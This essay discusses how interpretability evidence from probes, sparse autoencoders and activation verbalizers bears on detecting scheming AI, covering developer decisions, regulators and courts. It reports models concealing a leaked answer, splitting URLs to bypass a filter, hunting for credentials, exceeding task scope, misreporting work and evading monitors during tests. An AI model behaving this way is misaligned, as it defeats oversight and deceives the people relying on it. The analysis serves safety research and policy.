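# Interpretability evidence for a developer's own decisions and for persuading regulators and the public

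## Two uses of evidence from inside a model

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between the text it receives and the text it produces. One aim is to detect deception. A model that deceives well gives the same answers as an honest one, so its answers may not reveal the deception. Researchers have therefore built tools to look for signs of it in the model's internal computations. A developer that finds such a sign can act on it privately by testing the model further, retraining it or holding it back. It can also present the finding to people outside the company and ask them to act. Evidence good enough for the developer's own decision may be much too weak to persuade a regulator or a court.

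Suppose a developer has built a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal state and scores it for deception. In a series of tests, staff plant a fake chance to escape. Halfway through an ordinary coding job, the model finds what look like passwords to an outside server it could copy itself to. It finishes the job without using or mentioning the passwords. Yet the probe scores are clearly higher in these tests than in the same job without the passwords. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gave the core of this example in one line of *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025).

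The developer can run more tests, review the model's earlier work, delay the release, or retrain the model and see whether the scores fall. It can do any of these without being certain, and nobody outside the company has to understand the probe. A regulator that wanted the model off the market would be in a much weaker position. It would have to use a probe score to argue that a model that passed every test is dangerous, against a company that would lose money if the argument succeeded. The company could reply that the scores rose because the text was about escaping, or because the model recognized that it was being tested.

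The worry behind such a test is scheming, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend and hides this from the people overseeing it. The probe scores are internals evidence, which comes from a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) or its other internal computations. Behavioral evidence comes from what the model says and does. Most of it is in the transcript, the record of the model's inputs, outputs, tool use and, where the developer keeps it, chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out before or between its actions). Evidence is legible when people outside a small group of specialists can judge for themselves what it means and how strong it is. A transcript of a model copying itself to an outside server would be legible to many people, but a raised probe score is not legible to most outsiders, meaning the regulators, legislators, courts,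 journalists and members of the public who do not control the model.

Transcripts are also incomplete evidence of a model's goals. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, FAR.AI describes a model that its researchers trained to put the word "incidentally" into answers to physics questions and to deny having this goal. When a monitor that saw only the model's text questioned it, the model denied the goal convincingly unless the prompt contained a password. Someone who knew to look for the word could still find it in the physics answers. A transcript would contain even less evidence of a hidden goal that had not yet affected the model's work.

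### How the tools work

A linear probe is the simplest way to read activations. Researchers collect passages in which a model is deceptive and passages in which it is honest, record the activations on each, and fit a set of weights that separates the two groups. On a new passage, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. The probe fires if the score exceeds a threshold. With three activations of 0.5, −1 and 2, weights of 0.4, −0.2 and 0.9, and b at zero, the score is 2.2, so the probe would fire at a threshold of 2. A real model has thousands of activations per layer for every word or part of a word. Researchers usually set the threshold by running the probe on innocent material and fixing the false positive rate, the share of innocent cases flagged.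 A small change in that rate can greatly change how many real cases the probe catches. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behavior in AI agents, a probe for falsification caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%.

Probing began as a diagnostic for learning what information a trained network holds and at which layer. Researchers have since adapted it for live monitoring, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) attributes much of its appeal to how little extra computation it needs, since a probe reuses numbers the model has already computed. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) compare an indicator of deception to the "check engine" light in a car. Both signal that something may be wrong and that somebody should investigate, but the deception indicator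 has been less thoroughly tested. Car engineers can break an engine on purpose and see whether the light comes on. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the examples they would need for testing, ones they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers do not have to choose a concept in advance. The SAE is a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few fixed patterns, called features, drawn from a very large set. A useful feature tends to be active when some recognizable concept is present. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active, so a label such as "strategic manipulation" is an interpretation of those passages. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), its report on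 the model's capabilities and safety tests, describes using this method on transcripts from training. Anthropic flagged a transcript when a feature of concern reached the 99th percentile of a comparison set. The "strategic manipulation" feature picked out an episode in which the model searched for and found files on how its task would be scored. The company also had to discard transcripts in which the model was only reading about a concept, or writing fiction in which a character invoked it, because the features are also active in those cases.

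An activation verbalizer is a model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025) describes an early form, trained on questions with known answers. A researcher inserts activations into a prompt next to a question about them, and the oracle replies in words. The method in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) doesn't need known answers. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short text, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone, and training rewards the pair for a close match. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that the rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals. It also notes that nothing in this training objective requires the text to be readable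 or to bear any relation to what the activation encodes. The texts contain some invented details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the prompt, so the researchers give more weight to themes that recur across neighboring words than to any single claim.

Anthropic applied its verbalizer to a test in which Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In runs where the model chose not to blackmail and wrote nothing about being tested, the verbalizer produced lines such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. Anthropic found signs of it on 26% of the problems in a widely used coding benchmark and in less than 1% of the ordinary conversations it checked. A model that recognizes the planted passwords as a trap may leave them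 alone for that reason, so its good conduct is weaker evidence than it seems. That recognition could also explain the raised probe scores.

Steering tests whether a direction in the activations affects what the model does. Researchers add the direction to the activations, or suppress it, while the model is writing, and compare the results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and which Claude normally finished with "rabbit." They edited the verbalizer's description, replacing the rabbit with a mouse and the carrots with cheese, then converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations at the line break. The steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Other results are harder to interpret. In one Mythos Preview transcript, the model had searched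 for credentials it lacked. Anthropic found that moderately amplifying an "unsafe and risky code" feature reduced this searching, because the model began to refuse the task. Suppressing the feature also reduced it, because the model then attempted the task by ordinary means.

### Greenblatt's argument

For Greenblatt, the difficulty with internals evidence is that a probe score or a feature does not show anyone a model doing something wrong. He starts from a common hope in AI safety that people will inspect a model's behavior, catch it doing something egregiously bad and turn the incident into legible evidence, which will trigger a strong response, such as withdrawing the model or spending much more on safety. Internals evidence might extend this hope to harder cases, where a model has done nothing wrong despite determined attempts to provoke it, or where its harmful action is too subtle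 or complex for people to see the harm.

Greenblatt thinks evidence from a model's internals is unlikely, by itself, to persuade the relevant people to take a strong step. He considers a case in which researchers have trained an add-on to report honestly what a model expects to happen. The add-on reports that some action would have very bad consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident. People study the action and listen to an explanation, but still cannot see how the harm would come about. Even if theory and experiment both supported the add-on extremely well, which Greenblatt considers quite unlikely, he does not expect its report to lead to a strong step. He applies the same reasoning to a tool that decodes deceptive reasoning from a model, and to a deception probe that fires when the model gets a fake chance to escape.

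Greenblatt concludes that evidence leading to strong and costly action must rest at least partly on behavior that many people can understand. Internals evidence can contribute if behavior supports it fairly directly. For instance, it could be enough if a tool decoded malign reasoning from a model and that reasoning predicted what the model then did. The behavior would have to be serious, however. One commenter on the post suggested that a model's statements about what it would do, or its musings in a chain of thought, would not convince people. Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, replied that Greenblatt mainly meant an action that was actually dangerous.

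Greenblatt notes in passing that even solid behavioral evidence may not be enough. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) give some reason to agree. In *Position*, they argue that many studies of deception and similar misbehavior read too much into what models do, because of ambiguous concepts, fragile datasets and too few experiments that test causes. They want firmer evidence before such studies guide decisions on deployment or regulation. People who need to persuade outsiders still seem to use behavioral evidence. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team saying that the purpose of the blackmail test was to have "results that are visceral enough to land with people" when describing the risk to policymakers. The remark is evidence of what one researcher expected to work, but doesn't establish how policymakers responded.

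Some techniques extend what people can understand. In debate, for example, AI systems argue over an action and may show exactly what is wrong with it and how to check. Greenblatt writes that once actions become too complex for such techniques, a misaligned model could do harm without leaving any legible evidence of misalignment.

### Uses that need no broad persuasion

A good part of Greenblatt's post lists uses for internals evidence that don't require it to convince many people. The most direct is finding behavioral evidence that testers would otherwise miss. If a probe fires on escape opportunities, testers can construct many more, of different kinds, and see whether the model ever takes one. He warns that with enough searching, testers might be able to make any model look misaligned, so they need to be able to show that they did not search too hard.

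A developer can also use a detector to choose among remedies, by trying several changes that might remove or prevent scheming and keeping those that improve the detector's readings. A reader asked how this differed from optimizing against the detector, and worried that it would probably produce misalignment the detector could no longer pick up. Greenblatt answered that he meant trying a range of plausible approaches and picking the ones that look better, which he expected to work better than training the model directly to lower the reading. He accepted that either procedure makes the detector less reliable, potentially much less. Anthropic made a similar distinction with Mythos Preview. According to the model's system card, the company sometimes fixed training problems it found by monitoring features, but never used the feature activations as a direct training signal.

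Some people will find the evidence convincing even if most do not, and those at the developer can change their own practice. They might check the model's work more closely, keep it away from sensitive tasks, or adjust the control protocol, the set of safeguards meant to limit harm even from a model that is working against its users. Greenblatt assumes that such changes would have to preserve most of the model's usefulness, since unconvinced colleagues will not accept a large loss. The evidence may also win a little support from people it does not fully persuade, which could help when safety staff ask for a modest budget or a few more weeks of testing.

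A developer could avoid the need for persuasion by promising, before anyone has seen a result, to take specified steps if a specified detector fires. Greenblatt imagines a legally binding contract, in effect a bet between people who worry more about misalignment and people who worry less. The parties would then argue about the detector's quality before they knew which of them the result would hurt. He adds that somebody must enforce the commitment well. This is hard when only the developer can run the detector.

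In a later edit he added that internals evidence can help people interpret behavior they have already seen, by giving minor or moderate support to one reading of it. Anthropic gives an example from an early version of Mythos Preview. A task's instructions barred the model from reading certain database records, which held the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted the leaked figure without disclosing this, and it widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. The transcript alone is enough to establish the concealment, because the model wrote out its reasoning about how the margin should look. It is less clear from the text whether the model meant to find the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, and features associated with cheating became strongly active once the answer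 appeared. Anthropic took this as a sign that the search was an accident.

### How far the argument has support

Greenblatt's central claim is a prediction about how regulators, executives and other decision-makers would respond to a kind of evidence that few of them have seen. He supports it with a thought experiment and cites no study of how such people weigh technical findings. One commenter told him that the claim was probably right but not well argued, and suggested looking at cases in which societies did act against a risk, such as the ban on CFCs (the chemicals that damage the ozone layer) and the regulation of tobacco. Greenblatt partly agreed, writing that he had thought the example made the claim too obvious to need a long argument, but that he should have spelled it out more. By contrast, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects that seeing inside models will help rally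 support for dealing with these risks.

Shlegeris has expressed a doubt much like Greenblatt's. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability is worth pursuing as one layer of defense among several but will not give high reliability. In the comments on the post, Shlegeris agreed with most of this and added that a developer might want to do more than find a deceptive model. It might also want to convince other people that it has found one, and he was "somewhat skeptical" that non-behavioral methods would do that. Or it might want to safely deploy a model it already knows to be scheming, and he did not think interpretability would obviously help much with that either. He gave no further argument for his doubt about persuasion, and his agreement with Greenblatt adds little independent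 support because the two work together.

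## When a developer can act on a weak internal signal

A developer that gets a worrying probe reading does not have to settle whether its model is scheming. It has to decide whether a particular step, such as running more tests or cancelling a launch, is worth the cost given how likely scheming now looks. The standard approach is to compare expected losses, and to act when

p × L > C

Here p is the probability that the model is scheming, L is the loss that the step would avert if it is, and C is the cost of the step, which the developer bears in either case. Dividing by L turns the rule into a threshold, so the developer acts when p is greater than C/L.

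Suppose a scheming model would do harm that the developer values at 1,000 units, and that more testing, retraining, or withdrawing the model would each avert all of it. If more testing costs 1 unit, it is worth doing when the probability that the model is scheming is above 0.1%. If retraining costs 50 units, the threshold is 5%, and if withdrawal costs 500, the threshold is 50%. These figures are invented, and a real developer could only guess at its own, but the order of the costs is realistic. Staff can read a flagged transcript in an afternoon. A developer that retrains a model can go back to the earlier version if the alarm was false. Withdrawing a product is harder to undo, because customers who have moved to a competitor may not return.

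The steps also differ in how much loss they avert. More tests avert loss only if the results change what the developer does. Retraining may fail, and if it worked only half the time, it would avert 500 units on average instead of 1,000, and its threshold would rise from 5% to 10%.

### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its model is scheming. It then runs a probe that fires on 95% of scheming models and 1% of models that aren't scheming, and the probe fires.

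Imagine 10,000 models in the same position. A hundred of them are scheming, and the probe fires on 95 of those. The other 9,900 are innocent, and it fires on 99 of those. So 95 of the 194 models with a hit are scheming, or about 49%. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(scheming, given a hit) = (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.49

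Now suppose a critic persuades everyone that the false positive rate is really 10%. The probe would then fire on 990 of the innocent models, and only 95 of its 1,085 hits would come from scheming ones, so a flagged model would have about a 9% chance of being a schemer.

| Step | Invented threshold | At 49% (false positive rate 1%) | At 9% (false positive rate 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tests | 0.1% | Worth doing | Worth doing |
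| Retraining | 5% | Worth doing | Worth doing |
| Withdrawal | 50% | Just short | Far short |

The critic's argument has cut the probability to less than a fifth of what it was, but the developer should still do the same things. Retraining is worthwhile unless the false positive rate is above about 18%. Running more tests is worthwhile at any false positive rate, because even if the probe fired on every innocent model, the probability would stay close to the original 1%, which is ten times the threshold for testing. The developer therefore had reason to run more tests even before the probe fired.

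The case for withdrawal is far more sensitive to the probe's error rates. If the false positive rate were 0.9% instead of 1%, the probability would be about 52% and the developer should withdraw the model. Nobody can currently measure the rate to within a tenth of a percentage point. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, which makes both of the probe's error rates hard to estimate. An opponent of withdrawal therefore needs to raise only a little doubt about the probe, whereas opposing retraining would require discrediting most of its evidence.

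Steps that take little effort can also move the probability toward the threshold for a more drastic step. Suppose staff read the flagged transcript, and such readings correctly dismiss 80% of false alarms and wrongly dismiss 10% of real cases. If staff don't dismiss the hit, the 9% probability that it is real rises to about 30%, and the 49% probability rises to about 81%. In the second case, the developer has reached the threshold for withdrawal by reading a transcript, which it could justify at a tiny fraction of that probability.

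The calculation treats the hit as one independent observation, which real monitoring seldom produces. Developers run probes over thousands of transcripts. If a probe fires on 1% of innocent transcripts and the developer checks 100 transcripts from an innocent model, the chance of at least one hit is about 63%, assuming the errors are unrelated. The calculation therefore needs an error rate for whole models. Using the rate for single transcripts makes a lone hit look much more alarming than it is. Two independent hits would raise the probability to about 99%, but repeated hits may not be independent. A probe that fired because a text was about escaping will probably fire on the next text about escaping, so the second hit adds almost nothing.

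A clean reading can lead a developer to stop testing too early. If the probe had not flagged the model, the same calculation would have lowered the probability of scheming from 1% to about 0.05%, below the threshold for more tests, and a developer following the numbers mechanically would have stopped there. The 0.05% figure depends heavily on the probe's 95% detection rate. If the probe in fact caught only half of scheming models, the probability after a clean reading would be about 0.5%, and stopping would be a mistake.

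### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview in training

Anthropic attached a very small consequence to a very weak signal when it monitored Claude Mythos Preview. Staff started with a list of concepts that included deception, unsafe behavior, evaluation awareness, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend). An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts and used them to find the SAE features corresponding to each concept. Staff also added features they had noticed while investigating individual transcripts.

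They then sampled transcripts at intervals during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how the model behaves. Claude clustered the transcripts that passed the 99th-percentile cutoff and helped filter out the harmless ones. People then read the clusters that looked most concerning.

A percentile cutoff mainly controls how much material people have to read. For any given feature, about 1% of material resembling the comparison set will exceed the cutoff, whether or not anything is wrong. Such a flag is much weaker evidence than the hit in the worked example, and it only made a person more likely to read a transcript.

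In one of the three flagged episodes that Anthropic describes, the model had to delete files as part of a code change. Because of a bug in the training scenario, it had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. While it considered doing this, a feature that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The workaround produced a valid solution, but Anthropic was concerned that training on such an episode could teach the model to ignore an implied restriction even when it internally represented doing so as morally wrong, and that the habit could spread to other situations.

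A developer can repair a broken training task without deciding whether the model is scheming or represents anything like guilt. Even if the feature that led the developer to the task is mislabeled, the repair still fixes a bug. Anthropic does not say how many training problems it found and fixed this way.

It is hard to tell how much the features added to what ordinary reading would have found. Anthropic also sampled several hundred thousand training transcripts and had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarize them and rate each summary for surprising or concerning behavior. The most notable discovery from that review, which staff could see from the text alone, was that Mythos Preview sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that let it take a shortcut on its task. It attempted this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Comparing the problems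 that only the features revealed with those that only the transcript review revealed would show what the features added, but Anthropic's account of the monitoring does not include that comparison.

### The 24-hour check

Anthropic had previously let its staff use a new model as soon as a version looked ready on tests run during training. That included agentic use, in which the model works through many steps with tools and can act on the company's own systems. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a 24-hour check before allowing this. It did so because early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable, and it worried about the damage a misaligned model could do from inside its infrastructure. No alarming probe reading prompted the change. In the decision rule, L had risen. A one-day delay is a small burden, so a larger possible loss can justify it even if p stays the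 same.

During the 24 hours, only a small testing group had access to the model. Staff from Anthropic's alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They gave the model a week's worth of real prompts from internal coding work and monitored its responses. They also checked whether it was deliberately underperforming (sandbagging) on tests of dangerous capabilities, and how well it could evade safeguards. Security specialists tried to get it to steal root cryptographic keys or copy out its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

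Evidence from the model's internals played a supporting role. The team ran a large automated audit in which another AI system put the model through many scenarios, then ran a variant that used steering to suppress the model's awareness of being evaluated. Comparing the model's behavior in the two audits, as the testers did, can show whether it behaves well partly because it recognizes a test.

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal keys or weights, even under pressure. The testers also found it meaningfully better than its predecessor at completing covert side tasks without a monitor flagging them, and it sometimes misrepresented its work by claiming to have completed steps it had not. Research leadership reviewed the recommendation and lifted the block. The first early version became available inside the company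 on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic later acknowledged that the check had missed the most concerning behaviors it saw in the model, which appeared only during monitored internal use. Early versions searched the memory of running programs for credentials that Anthropic had chosen not to give them. One posted internal technical material on a public page, though the user had not wanted it published. Another, asked to stop one evaluation, took down similar evaluations that other staff were running. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions, and adjusted the training several times in response.

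The failure had some practical causes. The worst behaviors were rare and arose in long working sessions, which the automated auditor struggled to imitate. Because only a few testers had access, the model was used on fewer kinds of tasks, and the short window pushed people toward looking for blatant failures. Anthropic did have a weak signal from monitoring training, which had shown loosely similar forms of reward hacking. This raised some concern, but Anthropic could not tell how the behavior would carry over to real use. After the incidents, it concluded that these early models had posed more risk than it had realized when it first deployed them internally.

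The case shows that a developer can misjudge L and C in the rule as well as p. A model with access to real systems can do things that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a company's material, so letting staff use one is a larger and less reversible decision than it looks. The case also shows that a clean result from a short test is weak evidence. The 24-hour check looked for the most acute problems, as Anthropic designed it to, and the company plans to repeat it for future models, with more tests inside the software in which the model works.

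### Internals evidence in later release decisions

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners for defensive security work because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, not because Anthropic suspected it of scheming. Evidence from the model's internals suggested that it privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioral test suite. Anthropic judged this rate low enough, together with its other evidence, for the behavioral results to give a reasonably comprehensive picture. A much higher rate might have weakened that judgment.

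Anthropic monitored far more of the training for its next major release, in June 2026. It trained probes for dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and evaluation awareness, and ran them on every transcript during most of post-training, according to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 (2026). A separate Claude-based investigator then used an activation verbalizer to search the concerning transcripts for places where the model's internal state did not fit its stated reasoning. In one transcript, the model's instructions forbade direct internet access, and a filter had just rejected its attempt to fetch a web page. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, then split the web address into fragments to try to get past the filter. The verbalizer's description of its activations at that point included "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter."

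Anthropic again addressed some training problems that the monitoring had revealed. It also limited what it would infer from the verbalizer, which can invent details. Anthropic wrote that a description alone indicates that the model associates its situation with some concept, but does not establish that the model is reasoning about that concept or acting on it. The company released Fable 5 to the public. The safeguards that distinguished it from Mythos 5, a version of the same model for trusted partners, were mainly meant to prevent its misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

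By July, Anthropic was using its internal tools for a somewhat different purpose. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) puts the internals analysis under the heading of whether the rest of the assessment is reliable, and presents the tools as a way to look for intent without trusting what the model writes. One reason to want this was that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested a version of Opus 5 before release, found that the model could reliably tell the institute's tests from real use when asked to. The institute could not be confident that the model's good conduct in the tests would carry over to real use.

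Anthropic applied the investigator to transcripts that its behavioral monitoring had already flagged. One came from an expense-auditing task in which a single receipt triggered two overlapping rules, so adding both charges would count it twice. The model wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, the verbalizer produced phrases such as "maybe the grader is lenient," although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total and left out the note. The verbalizer's output helps explain this error, but a careful reader could find the error in the transcript alone. If a model hid its intentions well, behavioral monitoring would have nothing to flag, so an analysis that starts with flagged transcripts would probably miss it. Most of the transcripts also came from an early version of the model, not the released one.

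Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes much the same procedure, again on transcripts that behavioral monitoring had flagged and mostly with an early version. Some of the patterns sound serious. In some transcripts, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, although the verbalizer's output suggested it had already decided to. In others, it took an action that it internally represented as wrong but described as routine. Anthropic considered the patterns as a whole consistent with earlier models, did not regard any of them as a sign of significant misalignment, and released the model.

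In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low." It said it had become less certain after recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had also rated this risk higher for Mythos Preview than for earlier models, though still very low, citing mainly the model's greater capabilities. The company did not give an internal finding as the reason in either case.

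From April to September 2026, internals evidence informed Anthropic's release decisions, but nothing in these four cards suggests that it changed one. This is roughly what the decision rule predicts, because weak evidence should affect training long before it affects a release. If a developer fixes a problem in training, the problem may be gone by the launch decision. But the record would look the same if Anthropic gave internal findings little weight. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need to know which training changes began with an internal finding, and what Anthropic would have done about the release if those changes had failed.

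### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had made the costlier kind of decision and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behavior than in the model's predecessor. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to do without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on how it reported its work to users.

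The press accounts, which mostly follow a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, describe behavioral evidence. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that Jain said the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the *Journal* did not name. OpenAI may also have looked at the model's internals, but none of the accounts mentions a probe or a similar tool. OpenAI's safety overview for an earlier model in the series, GPT-6 Astra, also describes safeguards based on behavioral evidence. It lists an alignment evaluation that can block internal use, and monitoring of everything the model does in a task, including its chain of thought.

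The decision did not depend on an estimate of whether the model was scheming, because a model that takes unauthorized actions and misreports its work is a bad product whatever the cause. Testers can observe both faults directly. A developer acting on a probe reading has to multiply the possible harm by an uncertain probability that a hidden problem exists. The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra almost certainly existed, so the remaining questions were how often they occurred, how much harm they would do, and whether the model's better work made up for them.

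Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness," or stopping before a task is finished. The trait that makes a model persist through obstacles can also make it exceed its limits, and Jain said the balance was hard to find. OpenAI therefore gave up some performance as well as a launch date, a day before its annual conference for software developers.

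Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will investigate the cause of the problems and still use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, with further training that rewards the correct behavior. In the worked example's terms, OpenAI's decision falls somewhere between retraining a model and withdrawing it. The model had not yet gone on sale, so no customer had to give it up. A developer withdrawing a model already in wide use would face a higher C and might want stronger evidence.

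### When executives need persuading

The argument so far has treated the developer as one decision-maker with one set of estimates. In practice, the researcher who reads the probe usually cannot cancel the launch, and the executive who can may know little about probes and have a lot to lose by cancelling. If commercial pressure within the company is strong enough, safety staff need evidence that non-specialists can understand to persuade their own executives, and the evidence needed for internal decisions starts to resemble the evidence needed to persuade regulators and the public.

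In August 2026, OpenAI said it was pausing some work on its models over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that this difference could put the two companies on different release schedules while both prepared for expected stock market listings. An executive who delays a model at such a time may see a competitor release one, and will have to explain the delay to investors.

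In the decision rule, pressure of this kind raises C. If an executive puts the loss from withdrawal at 1,000 units instead of 500, and still values the harm at 1,000, the threshold rises from 50% to 100%, which no evidence can reach. The executive may also start with a lower estimate of the danger than a safety researcher does. An executive who puts the chance of scheming at 0.1% before the probe fires, and accepts the critic's false positive rate of 10%, will put it at about 0.9% afterwards, which is below the 5% threshold for retraining. A safety researcher who agrees with the executive about how the probe works, but started at 1%, will arrive at 9% and want to retrain.

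Running more tests is justified even with this disagreement, because 0.9% is nine times the threshold for them. The safety team may also have the authority to run them, since reading flagged transcripts or building another set of scenarios often takes some staff time and computing power but no decision from the chief executive. The objection is therefore weakest against small steps like these and strongest against delaying or cancelling a release. This fits Greenblatt's assumption that unconvinced colleagues will tolerate only changes that preserve most of a model's usefulness.

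Executives are also easier to persuade than outsiders in some respects. They can ask for the probe's past results, have a second team repeat the test, or order a new experiment and wait for the result. They know which of their researchers tend to raise false alarms, and they can read confidential transcripts in full. They do not have to justify a delay to a hostile party with its own experts. An executive who does not understand probes still cannot interpret a reading, but has more reason than an outsider to trust the people who can.

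A company can reduce its safety staff's need to persuade others by blocking a model's use until a review clears it. People who want to use the model then have to wait for the reviewers, whereas if it went into use by default, the safety staff would have to make the case for stopping it. Anthropic's 24-hour check and OpenAI's blocking evaluation both work this way for internal use. An ambiguous reading of the model's internals can have more influence under this arrangement, because it only has to give the reviewers a reason to keep testing. But leadership can still overrule the reviewers or set them an easy test, and a 24-hour limit is itself a concession to people who want the model soon.

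## What regulators, courts and the public must be shown

Executives who are unsure about a probe reading can order another test, but a court eventually has to rule. If the evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses. Evidence from a model's internals is usually inconclusive at present, so a worrying probe reading could hold up a release if the developer must prove that its model is safe, but have no effect if the government must prove that the model is dangerous.

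In an ordinary American civil case, the party that sues must show that its claim is more likely true than not. That standard stays just above 50% however large the possible harm is, whereas the threshold for action under the developer's decision rule falls as the harm grows. In the worked example, a 49% chance of scheming easily justified retraining the model, but it would fall just short in a court that had to decide whether the model was scheming. A law can avoid this problem if it is worded to require proof of a risk instead. A government that could not prove a model was scheming might still prove that there was a 9% chance of it, and argue that 9% was too high.

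### Who has to persuade whom

A developer can withdraw its own model without anyone else's agreement, and has to persuade outsiders only if it wants them to act, such as by passing a law that also binds its competitors. No formal burden of proof applies to a public warning, but legislators can ignore it, and companies and politicians who oppose regulation benefit if the public doubts it. A specific warning also carries a legal risk. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot," according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California later sued OpenAI over the attack, relying partly on the company's admissions.

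When an employee contradicts the developer, the developer gains from doubt and controls most of the evidence. An employee who has seen a probe reading cannot give outsiders the model to repeat the test. But such an employee needs little proof to be protected under California law. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models (the most capable ones), protects certain employees who disclose information if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer's activities endanger public health or safety. A high reading from a probe with a good record might provide reasonable cause, which would protect the employee's job but would not oblige the state to do anything about the model.

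An outside auditor may get better access than a departing employee can offer, and the federal government is pushing developers to hire auditors. In September, the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord with President Donald Trump that included internal and external safety audits, though Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that it is voluntary. But developers often pay their auditors. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, has warned that auditors who need no license will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available." Such an auditor has little reason to risk a contract by reporting a probe result that the client disputes.

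A government that restricts a product usually has to justify the restriction under a statute, and the company can challenge it in court, so doubt helps the company. If the law requires approval before release, doubt hurts the company, because an unanswered question keeps the product off the market.

### Reporting rules in California and the EU

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. A California State Assembly analysis lists four kinds. Three involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth covers deception, even if no one is hurt. It applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" and does so "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior." The law firm Goodwin (2025) quotes a further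 condition, that the deception must show "materially increased" catastrophic risk.

A probe result alone would not meet this definition. In the test with the planted passwords, a raised score might suggest that the model considered taking them, but the definition covers only the use of deceptive techniques. Even if the model had taken the passwords and hidden the fact, the developer could argue that the exclusion applied, because staff had designed the test to elicit that behavior.

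The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because without it a developer that tested its model hard would have to file a report every time a test provoked deception, and might respond by testing less. But it also removes many of the cases in which a developer has its clearest evidence. A federal proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, excludes more. It covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing," where red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack, which prompted the bill, began inside such a test. SB 53's exclusion is narrower and seems not to cover that test, which OpenAI designed to measure hacking, not to see whether the model would deceive OpenAI.

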